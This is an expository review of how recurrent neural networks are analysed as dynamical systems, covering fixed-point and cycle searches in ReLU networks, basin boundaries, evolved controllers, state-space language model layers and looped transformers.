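Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), found that networks performing many tasks reused the same dynamical motifs. A dynamical motif is a recurring piece of the flow, such as a stable equilibrium that holds a decision or a line attractor that holds a number. Two tasks that both require memory can use the same motif. When tasks share motifs, the explanation grows with the number of motifs, which may be much smaller than the number of tasks.

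*Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* studied the same 15 tasks with a 256-unit network. It measured how disturbances at one time affected later activity in each task and compared the results across tasks. The effects stayed relatively local in tasks requiring an immediate reaction, but in memory tasks the network developed pathways that spanned the delay.

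Training may not be necessary to create motifs. *Multi-tasking via baseline control in recurrent neural networks* (2022) left the recurrent weights random and changed only the mean and variance of a constant background input. This moved the network between kinds of dynamics that can each serve a different task, including one in which equilibria and chaos coexist and one with two separate chaotic states.

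### Large random networks can be easier to describe

Mean-field theory replaces the N neurons of a large random network with one typical neuron. In *Chaos in random neural networks* (1988), Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers applied it to the standard random model, in which the weights have mean zero and variance g²/N.

Each neuron's input is a sum of N small random terms. When N is large, this sum behaves like Gaussian noise η(t), and a typical neuron obeys dx/dt = −x + η(t). The noise comes from other neurons of the same kind within the network, so its correlation over time must equal g² times that of φ(x). The theorist looks for noise that meets this condition when it drives the neuron.

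When φ is the hyperbolic tangent, activity dies out if g is below 1. The neuron smooths its input, so the variance of x is at most the variance of η, which is g² times the average of φ(x)². Because |φ(x)| ≤ |x|, that average is at most the variance of x. The variance of x is therefore at most g² times itself, which is possible for g < 1 only if the variance is zero.

The equation no longer contains the number of neurons, so it describes networks of ten thousand neurons and of ten million, and it becomes more accurate as the network grows. The difficulty of describing a network therefore need not rise steadily with size. Very small networks have readable phase portraits, and very large random ones have simple statistics. The hardest networks to describe may be those in between, which have too many neurons for a readable portrait and too few neurons, or too much structure, for averaging to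 work.

The theory predicts how strongly a typical neuron's activity fluctuates and how long it stays correlated with its own past. But a network's useful behaviour usually depends on non-random structure in its weights. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) represents this structure by adding a low-rank matrix to a random one. The theory then tracks the low-rank directions explicitly and averages over the rest, so a few equations describe both the computation and the background activity.

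### Do evolved networks reduce in the same way?

The slow-point method does not depend on how a network acquired its weights, so anyone with the equations of a 50-neuron evolved controller could run the search today. It is an open question whether the results would be as simple as a line or a cube of memories.

Even gradient descent doesn't always produce the same structure. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared many networks on three tasks and found that the arrangement of equilibria varied much less than the activity patterns. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* goes further and describes networks trained on one task as dynamically equivalent. But *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found distinct mechanisms for the same task, though only a few. These results are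 easier to reconcile if we compare slow surfaces rather than exact lists of equilibria, as with the networks that remembered an angle.

Gradient descent may also favour simple solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) treats this as a known bias and looks for ways to overcome it. Evolution might lack this bias or have a different one. Mutations that don't affect the score can survive and accumulate, whereas gradient descent doesn't change a weight that has no effect on the error. An evolved connection matrix could therefore contain a lot of random structure even if the behaviour it produces is simple.

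Direct comparisons of evolved and gradient-trained networks have measured other properties. In *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, Hintze and Adami (2022) used transfer entropy to compare recurrent networks and found that information moved between groups of neurons in a more focused way in the evolved ones. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) trained one network by gradient descent and another with a genetic algorithm, and both balanced a pole perfectly. Given the same situations, the two networks agreed on which way to push more often than chance, but the distributions of their actions differed. On a separate task, networks trained by either method learned broad categories before narrow ones.

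Other comparisons suggest that evolved and trained networks may differ. In *Training spiking neuronal networks to perform motor control*, evolved networks and networks that learned from rewards showed noticeably different neural activity on a pole-balancing task. *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (2025) ran gradient training and evolution 20 times each on a chemical classifier. Five of the strongest links recurred in most of the gradient-trained solutions, while evolution appeared to sample more widely. If neural controllers behave similarly, an analyst should expect more variety among evolved solutions and be slower to generalise from one.

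Evolved networks may sometimes be tidier than gradient-trained ones. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and Lehman (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The one from an open-ended evolutionary search had a largely orderly internal structure, while the gradient-trained one was fragmented and tangled. But these networks generate images and have no dynamics to analyse, and an open-ended search is quite unlike selection for a fixed score.

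In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) considered systems that receive noisy evidence about a few hidden quantities and make several yes-or-no judgements about them. If the judgements are optimal and there are enough different ones, the system's state must contain an estimate of the hidden quantities. This theorem doesn't depend on the training method, so it also applies to evolved networks that meet its conditions. In the gradient-trained networks they examined, a two-dimensional continuous attractor held the estimate, but the theorem doesn't require an evolved network to store it that way.

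No published study appears to compare the slow points or phase portraits of evolved and gradient-trained recurrent networks on the same task. Such a comparison would have to account for two peculiarities of evolved controllers.

The first is that neurons in a CTRNN usually have different time constants. With a rank-one connection matrix, the equilibria would still come from a single equation, but the neurons would respond to the shared signal at different speeds, and the state would no longer stay close to one direction. Unequal time constants might help with slow points. In the controllers that Buckley and colleagues evolved, time constants could reach about 148 time units. Once the fast neurons have settled, a neuron that slow changes its output by less than 0.007 per unit of time, so a search for low values of q could find a surface of states that differ only in the values stored by the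 slow neurons.

The second is that a controller's actions change its input, so a slow-point search that holds the input fixed would miss the two behaviours of Buckley and colleagues' single-attractor controllers. The sentiment networks did not have this problem because their outputs could not change the next word of the review.

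## Networks whose limit sets can be computed exactly

Researchers can also start with a type of network that stays easier to analyse, instead of looking for a simpler description of one that already exists. The most developed option replaces the CTRNN's smooth activation curve with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, study networks of N such units that update in discrete steps:

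z[t+1] = Az[t] + W max(0, z[t]) + h

Here z lists the units' states, the diagonal matrix A sets how much of its own state each unit keeps, W holds the connection weights and h the biases. A unit is on if its state is positive and off otherwise. Each pattern of on and off units defines a region of state space with its own rule, which is linear apart from the constant h. There are up to 2ᴺ such regions.

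An equilibrium of such a network is usually called a fixed point, because the update leaves it unchanged. It is stable if every eigenvalue of its region's matrix has an absolute value below 1.

### Solving a two-unit network

Suppose two units, x and y, inhibit each other:

x[t+1] = 0.75x[t] − 0.5 max(0, y[t]) + 0.75

y[t+1] = 0.75y[t] − 0.5 max(0, x[t]) + 0.75

In the region where x is on and y is off, a fixed point must satisfy x = 0.75x + 0.75 and y = 0.75y − 1.5 + 0.75, so x = 3 and y = −3. Since x is positive and y is negative, this point lies in the region whose equations produced it and is a real fixed point.

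If both units are off, the equations give x = 3 and y = 3. At that point both units are on and different equations apply, so it is not a fixed point. Eisenmann and colleagues call such solutions "virtual".

| Region | Solution (x, y) | Inside the region? | Eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x on, y off | (3, −3) | Yes | 0.75, 0.75 | Stable |
| x off, y on | (−3, 3) | Yes | 0.75, 0.75 | Stable |
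| Both on | (1, 1) | Yes | 1.25, 0.25 | Saddle |
| Both off | (3, 3) | No | – | Virtual |

These four calculations prove that the network has exactly three fixed points, because each region's equations have only one solution. If a region's matrix had an eigenvalue of exactly 1, its equations could have no solution or a whole line of them.

Bifurcations are just as easy to calculate. If y's bias is b instead of 0.75, the stable point with x on moves to (3, 4b − 6) and the saddle to (8b/3 − 1, 2 − 4b/3). At b = 1.5 they meet at (3, 0), on the border between their regions, and vanish. The saddle meets the other stable point in the same way at b = 0.375, so the network has two stable fixed points exactly when b is between 0.375 and 1.5. Both collisions are border-collision bifurcations, which smooth networks such as CTRNNs don't have.

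For larger networks, a computer can check every region. At a million regions per second, this takes about one second for 20 units, 13 days for 40 and 36 years for 50. Cycles are much harder to check, because a cycle of k steps can pass through any of roughly 2ᴺᵏ sequences of regions, or about 10⁶⁰ for 20 units and ten steps.

### Searching without checking every region

Eisenmann and colleagues' algorithm, SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed Points), avoids most of these checks:

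1. Choose a cycle length k, starting with 1 for fixed points, and pick k regions at random.
2. Solve the linear equations for a cycle that visits those regions in that order.
3. Check whether each point of the solution lies in the region assumed for it. If so, and if the cycle is new, add it to the list.
4. Otherwise, take the regions where the points actually lie as the next guess and return to step 2.
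5. After a set number of failed guesses, start again from random regions. After a set number of restarts, move on to the next cycle length.

In the two-unit network, a search that starts with both units off first computes the virtual point (3, 3). That point lies in the region where both units are on, so the search solves that region's equations next and finds the saddle.

In two-unit networks, the number of guesses needed to find a first cycle grew only in proportion to the cycle's length. To test larger networks, Eisenmann and colleagues gave each one a known fixed point and counted how many regions the algorithm searched before finding it. The count grew extremely slowly with network size when connections were weak, and roughly with the square of the size when they were about as strong as in trained networks. They suggest this is because searches from many regions soon converge on the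 same few.

These tests measure how long the search takes to find one object, but the time needed for a complete list depends on how long it takes to find the last one. The convergence that makes the search fast can also make it miss objects. In the two-unit example, the search finds (3, −3) only if it starts in that point's region.

Ten unconnected copies of this pair have 20 units and, like the ten independent switches, 1,024 stable fixed points. A random start reaches each of these with probability 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. There are only 1,048,576 regions, so checking each once would be faster than sampling random starts and would also prove the list complete.

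Eisenmann and colleagues prove that the search takes at most linear time under conditions that require the norms of A and W (measures of their overall strength) to add up to less than 1. But, like a weakly connected CTRNN, such a network has a single fixed point that attracts every state, so an ordinary simulation would find it. More than 95% of the 361 trained networks they examined had norms between 1 and 3, outside the range the proof covers. Without those conditions, the guarantee depends on making enough random restarts to try every region, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of units.

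### Bifurcations during training

Eisenmann and colleagues used the search to explain why a network's error sometimes jumps during training. They trained a network with six state variables, 20 ReLUs and 272 parameters on the voltage of a rodent's cortical neuron. Twenty ReLUs have about a million on-off patterns, but the borders where they switch can divide a six-dimensional space into at most 60,460 regions. In the trained network, the neuron's spiking appeared as a stable cycle of 39 steps.

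The search traced one jump to a bifurcation in which a fixed point or cycle moves off to infinity as an eigenvalue approaches 1. The network had been reproducing the recording well before its states diverged. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that the gradient used in training becomes infinite at this kind of bifurcation and falls to zero at a border collision. In a network with nine state variables and 124 parameters, another jump coincided with a border collision that replaced a fixed point with a cycle.

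This is a practical way to use bifurcation analysis in a large parameter space because it follows only the path that training takes. For evolved ReLU networks, researchers could use the same search to compare the fixed points and cycles of a parent and its offspring and see what a mutation changed.

### Networks with only a few nonlinear units

The number of regions depends on the ReLUs, so making most units linear also keeps it small. *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues, 2024) introduced networks in which only P of the M units are ReLUs, giving at most 2ᴾ regions. A network with 25 units, six of them ReLUs, has at most 64 regions, so solving 64 small sets of equations gives a provably complete list of its fixed points.

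With so few regions, each can have its own symbol, and a trajectory becomes a sequence of symbols. In the two-unit example, a run starting with both units on and x slightly ahead stays in the "both on" region for a while, then moves to "x on, y off" and remains there. An analyst can draw the regions as a graph, with arrows for the moves between them. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) lists other properties the sequence can show, such as how long the network spends in each region and how often it switches.

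Brenner and colleagues trained almost-linear networks on data from the Lorenz and Rössler systems, two standard examples of chaos. The networks recovered the simplest known piecewise-linear descriptions of these systems. In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2026) applied such networks to a range of tasks and found operations such as gating in mostly linear dynamics.

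Having fewer ReLUs generally makes a network less accurate and harder to train. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) first derive a lower bound on the number needed. Each region normally contains at most one fixed point, so a system with Q fixed points needs at least Q regions, and therefore at least log₂ Q ReLUs. A system with five fixed points, for example, needs at least three ReLUs.

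Training such small networks directly rarely worked. Tamura and Tanaka therefore trained networks with ten ReLUs and chose some of these to turn into linear units, never merging regions that contained different fixed points. They then retrained the smaller network with the larger one as its teacher. The table shows how often each approach produced a minimal network for four chaotic systems, and how many of the fixed points in the reduced networks were in the right place:

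| Target system | Fixed points | Success, direct training | Success, reduction | Fixed points in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% | 99% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% | 96% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% | 81% |
| Dadras, 4 wings | 5 | 0% | 15% | 22% |

The reduced networks were generally more accurate than small networks trained directly but less accurate than the ten-ReLU originals. Success fell sharply as the number of Chua scrolls rose, so an almost-linear network may be hard to find even if one exists.

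### Computing the boundaries between basins

A list of fixed points doesn't show which starting states lead to which attractor. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, compute the boundaries between basins by building up the surface of states that flow into a saddle:

1. Find a saddle with SCYFI.
2. In the saddle's own region, this surface is flat. Its directions are the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have absolute values below 1.
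3. Choose random points on this flat piece and run the network backwards until they enter neighbouring regions.
4. In each new region, fit a flat or curved piece to the points that arrived there.
5. Repeat from the new pieces until no new regions appear or the search reaches a set limit.

To run the network backwards, the algorithm picks a region that the previous state might have been in. It tests each choice by stepping forwards again, and tries neighbouring regions if the result doesn't match. The method requires that no two states lead to the same next state, which is true if the determinants of all the regions' matrices have the same sign. A penalty during training encourages the signs to match, and applying it to only 1% of the regions was almost enough to make them match everywhere.

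In the two-unit example, all four determinants are positive, so the method applies. The boundary is the diagonal x = y, so whichever unit starts with the larger value stays on and switches the other off. Unequal weights would generally bend this line where it crosses into another region.

Eisenmann and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks trained to imitate several systems. Their quality score is close to 1 if states on the computed surface flow to the saddle while randomly chosen states miss it:

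| System imitated | State variables | ReLUs | Most regions possible | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 10 | 56 | 0.97 |
| Choice between two options | 15 | 6 | 64 | 0.95 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 20 | 1,351 | 0.78 |
| Cortical neuron | 25 | 6 | 64 | 0.76 |

These are large state spaces for this kind of analysis, since Eisenmann and colleagues say earlier methods work effectively only up to about five dimensions. They also analysed a network with 80 state variables and four ReLUs that imitates a human electrocardiogram. They found a point in its state space where a surface of states flowing into a saddle crosses a surface of states leaving one, which implies chaos.

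The network that imitates the cortical neuron has two attractors, a 38-step cycle for spiking and a fixed point for rest. The boundary between them is a curved 24-dimensional surface that nobody can draw, but the algorithm can measure distances to it. The boundary is 2.3 units from the nearest point of the cycle and 1.2 from the resting state, so starting the spiking takes a smaller push than stopping it. The 2025 preprint of *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* gave distances of 3.2 and 5.4, which imply the opposite. A plot might have exposed the error in two dimensions, but here an analyst would have to simulate the network from states on either side of the boundary to check.

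In chaotic systems, the surfaces can fold endlessly, and no finite set of flat or curved pieces can represent them. The algorithm also misses any boundary whose saddle the first search did not find. In the worst case, its running time doubles with each added ReLU, although it hardly rose in tests restricted to the regions the data visited.

### Does explaining a copy explain the original?

Most of the evolved controllers described earlier are CTRNNs, so these methods do not apply to them directly. Evolutionary search uses only a fitness score, so it could evolve ReLU or almost-linear networks instead. These methods can handle sharp corners in a unit's response curve if the pieces between them are straight, although Cliff, Husbands and Harvey regarded the corners in their units' curves as an obstacle to analysis. Researchers have to choose a ReLU or almost-linear network before evolution starts,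 and that choice might make it harder to evolve controllers for some tasks.

An analyst can study an existing CTRNN by training an almost-linear network to imitate it and then analysing the copy. The two-choice example in the table uses a similar approach. The original is a decision-making model with three smooth variables, two for competing groups of neurons and one for shared inhibition, and the copy has 15 variables.

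The original's equations treat the two groups identically and give them equal input. By symmetry, the boundary between the choices is the plane on which the groups are equally active, so whichever group is more active wins. In the copy, the boundary is a surface of many pieces in 15 dimensions, and it lies 0.34 from one attractor and 0.32 from the other. These distances are nearly equal, as expected from the original's symmetry, but the copy is harder to understand than the original. Copies are more useful when the original has too many neurons to analyse directly, or when its equations are unknown, as with a living cell.

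A copy can be accurate well beyond the behaviour it learned from. The copy of the Lorenz system learned only from states on the chaotic attractor, but the surfaces around its saddle closely matched those of the original equations.

However, networks that store the same memories can have different saddles, and can therefore respond differently to a disturbance. Like Sussillo and Barak, Tamura and Tanaka trained networks to store three bits. In Tamura and Tanaka's minimal networks, all the memory states were in the right places, but only 41% of the saddles were where they would be in an idealised solution. In the larger networks that had served as teachers, the figure was 28%, so the minimal networks' saddles cannot simply have come from their teachers.

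Even a copy made directly from the original's equations can be misleading. For example, the single CTRNN neuron with self-weight 6 can be approximated by replacing its S-shaped curve with three straight pieces: 0 for inputs below −2, 1 for inputs above 2, and a line with slope 1/4 in between. At a net input of −3, the copy has equilibria at 0, 0.50 and 1, close to the real ones at 0.07, 0.50 and 0.93. But the copy has two stable states for net inputs from −4 to −2, whereas the real neuron has them only from −3.415 to −2.585, so only the copy could store a bit at −2.3.

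Using more, shorter pieces would reduce this error. With three pieces per neuron, a 14-neuron CTRNN would have up to 4,782,969 regions, which a computer could check in seconds. With ten pieces per neuron, it would have up to 10¹⁴ regions, as many as there were starting states in the coarse grid, which was already impractical.

A proof that the copy's list of fixed points is complete therefore applies to the original only if the two networks' rules are guaranteed to differ by little enough everywhere, not just along recorded trajectories. Even without that guarantee, the copy is a good source of hypotheses. An analyst can test them by starting a root-finding search in the original near each of the copy's fixed points, and by simulating the original from states on either side of each predicted boundary.

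If the copy passes these tests, it can be used to explain why a robot switches behaviour after a large push but not a small one. It can't be used to identify which of the original network's connections cause the switch or to predict what a mutation would do, because its units don't correspond to the original's neurons.

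## Recurrent language models: which obstacles return

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Most are transformers, in which a step called attention lets each token use information directly from every earlier token, so the memory needed grows with the length of the text. A recurrent layer instead compresses the text so far into a fixed-size state, which it updates once per token.

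Recurrence has returned to some very large models, usually mixed with attention. Kimi (2026) introduced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of its 93 layers use a recurrent design called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and the other 24 use full attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that mixes recurrence and attention three to one. NVIDIA combines attention with Mamba, the best-known state-space design, in the 120-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and the 550-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

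Looped transformers are recurrent in another way. They send each token through the same block of layers several times before producing an output. The ones researchers have examined closely are much smaller, with at most 3.5 billion parameters.

### One response to each text

A state-space layer updates its state h with the rule

h(t) = A(x)h(t − 1) + B(x)x

Here x is the layer's input at the current token, A(x) sets how much of the old state to keep, and B(x) sets what to write. A "selective" layer computes A and B from x, so they change with every token. In Mamba, A is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own decay factor between 0 and 1.

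Suppose two copies of the layer start in different states and read the same text. Both add the same B(x)x at each token, so this term cancels when we subtract one state from the other. The difference d obeys

d(t) = A(x)d(t − 1)

If every decay factor is at most a, where a < 1, the difference after t tokens is at most aᵗ times its original size. For a = 0.9, the difference after 100 tokens is less than 0.003% of its original size. The layer therefore has only one long-run response to each text, which is called the echo state property.

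This removes two obstacles. Under constant input, the layer has exactly one equilibrium, however many numbers its state contains, whereas N unconnected bistable neurons have 3ᴺ. That equilibrium could vanish or lose stability only if a decay factor reached 1, which the bound rules out. The layer therefore has no bifurcations to map, so codimension hardly matters.

The argument also applies to a stack of such layers. As the first layer's states converge, the second layer's inputs become more and more alike, so its states converge too, and the same happens in each higher layer.

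*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves a weaker result that doesn't need the bound. The largest Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba block is never positive, so the block cannot be chaotic.

### Why gated recurrent units are harder

The cancellation works because A depends on the text but not on the state. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the older design used in some of the sentiment networks, the gates depend on both. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, studied a version without input:

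dh/dt = (1 − z)(tanh(U(r·h) + b) − h)

The update gate z and the reset gate r are functions of h with values between 0 and 1. Because 1 − z is always positive, the update gate changes how fast the state moves but not where the equilibria are.

A single unit has up to three equilibria and two unconnected units have up to nine, as with CTRNN neurons. When Jordan and colleagues let the reset gate vary, they found phase portraits with up to 11 equilibria and interpreted one of these portraits as a memory with five states.

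Two units can also oscillate. In one example, U rotates the state by an angle and multiplies it by 3, while the reset gate stays at one half. The equilibrium at zero is stable as long as 1.5 times the cosine of the angle is below 1. When the angle falls below about 48 degrees, a Hopf bifurcation creates a cycle. At a smaller angle, four saddle-node bifurcations occur simultaneously, producing the nine equilibria that two independent switches have.

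Jordan and colleagues catalogued the phase portraits they found for two-unit GRUs but could not say whether the catalogue was complete, and they left three-unit GRUs for future work. A state-space layer with two million numbers in its state has a simpler phase portrait than a two-unit GRU.

### When differences do not fade

The convergence argument needs a decay factor safely below 1, and trained models need not have one. This table shows how many tokens it takes to halve a difference:

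| Decay factor | Tokens needed to halve a difference |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 |
| 0.999999 | 693,147 |

Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra accept texts of up to about a million tokens. A number with the decay factor in the last row would take about 700,000 tokens to lose half its value, so it is effectively permanent over any ordinary document.

Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, show that Mamba's design guarantees very little. Each decay factor in Mamba is e^(−λΔ), where λ is a fixed rate and Δ is a timescale that the model computes from the input. For one small model trained on financial data, they could certify only that Δ stays above about 10⁻²¹. With λ = 1, a difference could then take 7 × 10²⁰ tokens to halve. This is the worst case over every possible input, and the model may never come near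 it. But with so weak a guarantee, the theorem about one response is nearly useless for real texts, much as an exact list of equilibria was nearly useless for the networks that remembered an angle.

Other designs allow differences that never fade. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, analyse KDA, whose transition matrix is

A = (I − βkkᵀ)Diag(α)

The vector k has length 1 and acts as an address, β sets how much of the old content at that address to erase, and α contains one gate for each row of the state. In standard KDA the gates are never negative, and all the eigenvalues are real. Differences between states still shrink as long as every gate stays below a fixed bound less than 1.

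Siems and colleagues let the gates range from −1 to 1 and β from 0 to 2. A single update can then rotate part of the state without changing its length. In the running-total task that illustrated the echo index, the layer rotates its state by 120 degrees for each unit it reads, so three starting totals stay distinct forever.

But a layer of this type can't have three separate stable responses, because the equation for d does not contain h. If small differences around one response fade, large ones do too, and there is only one response. If some differences persist, no response attracts all its neighbours. The rotating layer can therefore keep the total but cannot correct an error, so if something turns the state by one extra degree, the state remains one degree off.

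A 1.3-billion-parameter model with the extended ranges performed about as well at language modelling as one with standard KDA and ran at 96–97% of its speed, so larger models could adopt these ranges. The related designs RWKV-7 and GDN-2 go further and, by default, allow updates that enlarge differences.

Checking the eigenvalues of each token's update is not enough to rule out such growth. Suppose one token replaces the state (x, y) with (0, 2x) and another replaces it with (2y, 0). Both updates have only zero as an eigenvalue, yet alternating them quadruples x every two tokens. The bound has to be on how much each update can stretch the difference between two states.

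### Attention and generated text

The argument also fails for hybrids, because an attention layer stores a record of every earlier token, including those near the start, where the two copies still differed. The layer can use that record at later tokens, so the difference can keep affecting the output after the recurrent states have converged. This is one reason to include attention, since a purely recurrent model with a firm bound on its decay factors would lose information about the opening of a long document, however important it was.

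The argument also assumes that both copies read the same text. When a model writes, each token it produces becomes its next input, and two slightly different states can produce different tokens. A toy layer shows the consequence. Let

h(t) = 0.9h(t − 1) + 0.1x

For any fixed sequence of inputs, the difference between two states of the layer shrinks by 10% at every step, so the layer settles into the same response wherever it starts. Now suppose the layer outputs 1 when its state is positive and −1 otherwise, and takes that output as its next input, x. Positive starting states then approach 1 and the rest approach −1, so feedback has given the layer two attractors.

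The same thing happened with Buckley and colleagues' robots, whose two behaviours depended on feedback through the environment. When a language model is writing, the system to analyse includes the text, and usually also the random choice of each token and whatever the user types next.

### Changing input and dimension

Changing input is a more serious obstacle here than for robots, because A and B can change abruptly at every token. The phase portraits drawn with the input frozen are trivial, with one equilibrium each, and explain very little.

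Humphries and Midgley construct a case that shows why. They write the update for one number in the state as a weighted average,

h(t) = ah(t − 1) + (1 − a)c

where a is the decay factor and c is the equilibrium for the current token. Let c alternate between 1 and −1 in two runs. In the first run, the state moves about 8% of the way towards 1 and then about 5% of the way towards −1. In the second, these speeds are reversed. Every frozen portrait has the same equilibrium in both runs, but one state hovers around 0.24 and the other around −0.24.

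Their main theorem limits how far apart such runs can get. If c never exceeds M in size and differs between the runs by at most η, and the timescales differ by at most a factor of e^ρ, then two runs from the same start stay within η + 2M(e^ρ − 1) of each other, however long the text. In the example, this bound is 1.30 and the real gap is 0.49. For their trained models, bounds from the theorem were more than 100,000 times larger than any change they could produce by searching for damaging inputs, so the guarantee is valid but far too loose to describe what the models do.

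Writing out the update from the first token to the last gives a better substitute for the phase portrait. If the state starts at zero, the final state is the sum of the tokens' contributions, each multiplied by all the later decay factors. A contribution from ten tokens ago keeps 35% of its strength if every factor since then is 0.9. A single token with a factor of 0.01 erases almost everything before it. The sum is exact and shows which tokens contributed to a given state.

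It does not show what the state means, and the number of dimensions is again an obstacle to finding out. Each Mamba layer in Nemotron 3 Ultra has 256 heads, and each head stores 64 × 128 numbers, or 2,097,152 per layer. Given the layer's inputs, each number evolves separately along its own line, so its flow is no harder to draw than one neuron's. But the layers below compute those inputs with nonlinear operations, and nobody can interpret two million lines. Fadera's bound on the dimension of a network's responses doesn't help either, because it applies only to inputs from a smooth system with a few variables, and text doesn't come from such a system.

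### Models that repeat a block

Looped transformers can bring back conditions that suit a phase portrait. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model. Its first two layers convert the text into an embedding e. The model then draws a random starting state s₀ and repeatedly applies a block of four layers:

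s(i) = R(e, s(i − 1))

Training used 32 repetitions on average. Two final layers turn the last state into a prediction. e stays constant while the loop runs, so the system is autonomous and its fixed points are well defined.

The state has 5,280 numbers for each token, or 5.28 million for a text of 1,000 tokens. Checking stability is easier than the size of the state suggests, because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a disturbance at one token cannot affect earlier ones. The eigenvalues of the whole Jacobian are therefore those of one 5,280 × 5,280 matrix per token, and a computer can find them one token at a time.

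Geiping and colleagues followed the states of selected tokens through the loop and plotted them on six principal components. Many converged to a point. Others circled, including the state of the token "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette, and a few drifted steadily in one direction. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states. The researchers suggested that the circling might help with arithmetic and the drifting with counting repetitions.

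Later measurements suggest that these patterns are rare. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran Huginn for 128 repetitions on a set of school mathematics questions. Only about 0.02% of tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The long system prompt used for the original plots of circling raised this to 0.14%. In a Llama model converted into a loop, the figure rounded to zero. The percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but non-convergence was rare at every setting they tried.

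They also showed that a fixed point of the whole block is a cycle when viewed layer by layer. Each layer changes the state, and the last layer returns it to the value it had before the first.

Not every looped model converges. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared eight. They counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as large as its first:

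| Model | Parameters | Text supplied at every repetition? | Tokens that settled | Answer tokens with a final top choice after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | Yes | 98–100% | 33% |
| Parcae | 1.3 billion | Yes | 98–100% | 76–89% |
| Ouro, larger | 2.6 billion | No | 93–96% | 76–89% |
| Ouro, smaller | 1.4 billion | No | 10–19% | 76–89% |

The last three rows share a range because the study gives a single range for all models of these types. Blayney and colleagues found that the smaller Ouro was still drifting after many more repetitions. The larger Ouro's high score is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because the test covered only six repetitions, and shrinking steps can still add up to a long drift.

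Supplying the text at every repetition seems to matter most for stability. Blayney and colleagues found that, in randomly initialised networks, every design without it was unstable, while most designs with it reached a fixed point.

They then trained small Parcae models in which a single number, ρ, controlled how much of the state carried over from one repetition to the next. Training used at most 16 repetitions. Beyond that limit, the model's predictions remained steady at ρ = 0.25, but at ρ = 1 the state kept growing and the predictions got worse. This comparison is close to a one-parameter bifurcation diagram for a language model, and it has a practical use because it shows whether running the loop for longer is safe.

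### Are fixed points useful again?

Some designers now build models around fixed points. *Solve the Loop* (2026) introduces Attractor Models, which refine a state until another repetition would barely change it. Sussillo and Barak's search for slow points looks for states that meet the same condition. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) describes a split between developers who encourage fixed points and those who prefer a small, fixed number of repetitions. It also shows that models with suitable fixed points can share stored attention data across five repetitions, which cuts the memory for that data to a third and lowers average test scores by at most 0.4 points.

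Fixed points also help explain how a model responds to disturbances. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise to the starting state. Noise 50 times as large as the state had little effect on models that receive the input text at every repetition, which suggests a very wide basin of attraction. Models that receive it only once produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the state. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in those models the starting state is the text, so the noise destroys the input as well.

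A fixed point explains less in Huginn than in a robot's small network. It is a list of 5,280 numbers per token, which can be found by simulation alone. The interesting question is how the text determines those numbers. The embedding e serves as the parameters, as a few sensor readings did for the robot, but it has 5,280 values per token. An analyst could use numerical continuation to follow a fixed point while gradually changing one text's embedding into another's, and look for where a token's state stops settling and starts to circle. This would cover only a slice of a huge parameter space, but the slice could be chosen to answer a particular question.

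Convergence is also a poor guide to when the answer appears. In Parcae and both sizes of Ouro, the top choice for most answer tokens was already final after one pass through the loop, and the remaining passes mainly increased the model's confidence in it. Huginn needed 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to settle 90% of its top choices. These results hardly changed on harder mathematics problems, which is evidence against the idea that these models use the loop to work longer on difficult questions.

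### Reading the intermediate states

Many reasoning models write out their working, which people can inspect. Work done inside a loop leaves no such text, so researchers have tried tools developed for ordinary transformers, such as the logit lens and probes. The logit lens applies the model's final output layer to an intermediate state to see which token it favours. A probe is a simple classifier trained to extract information from the state.

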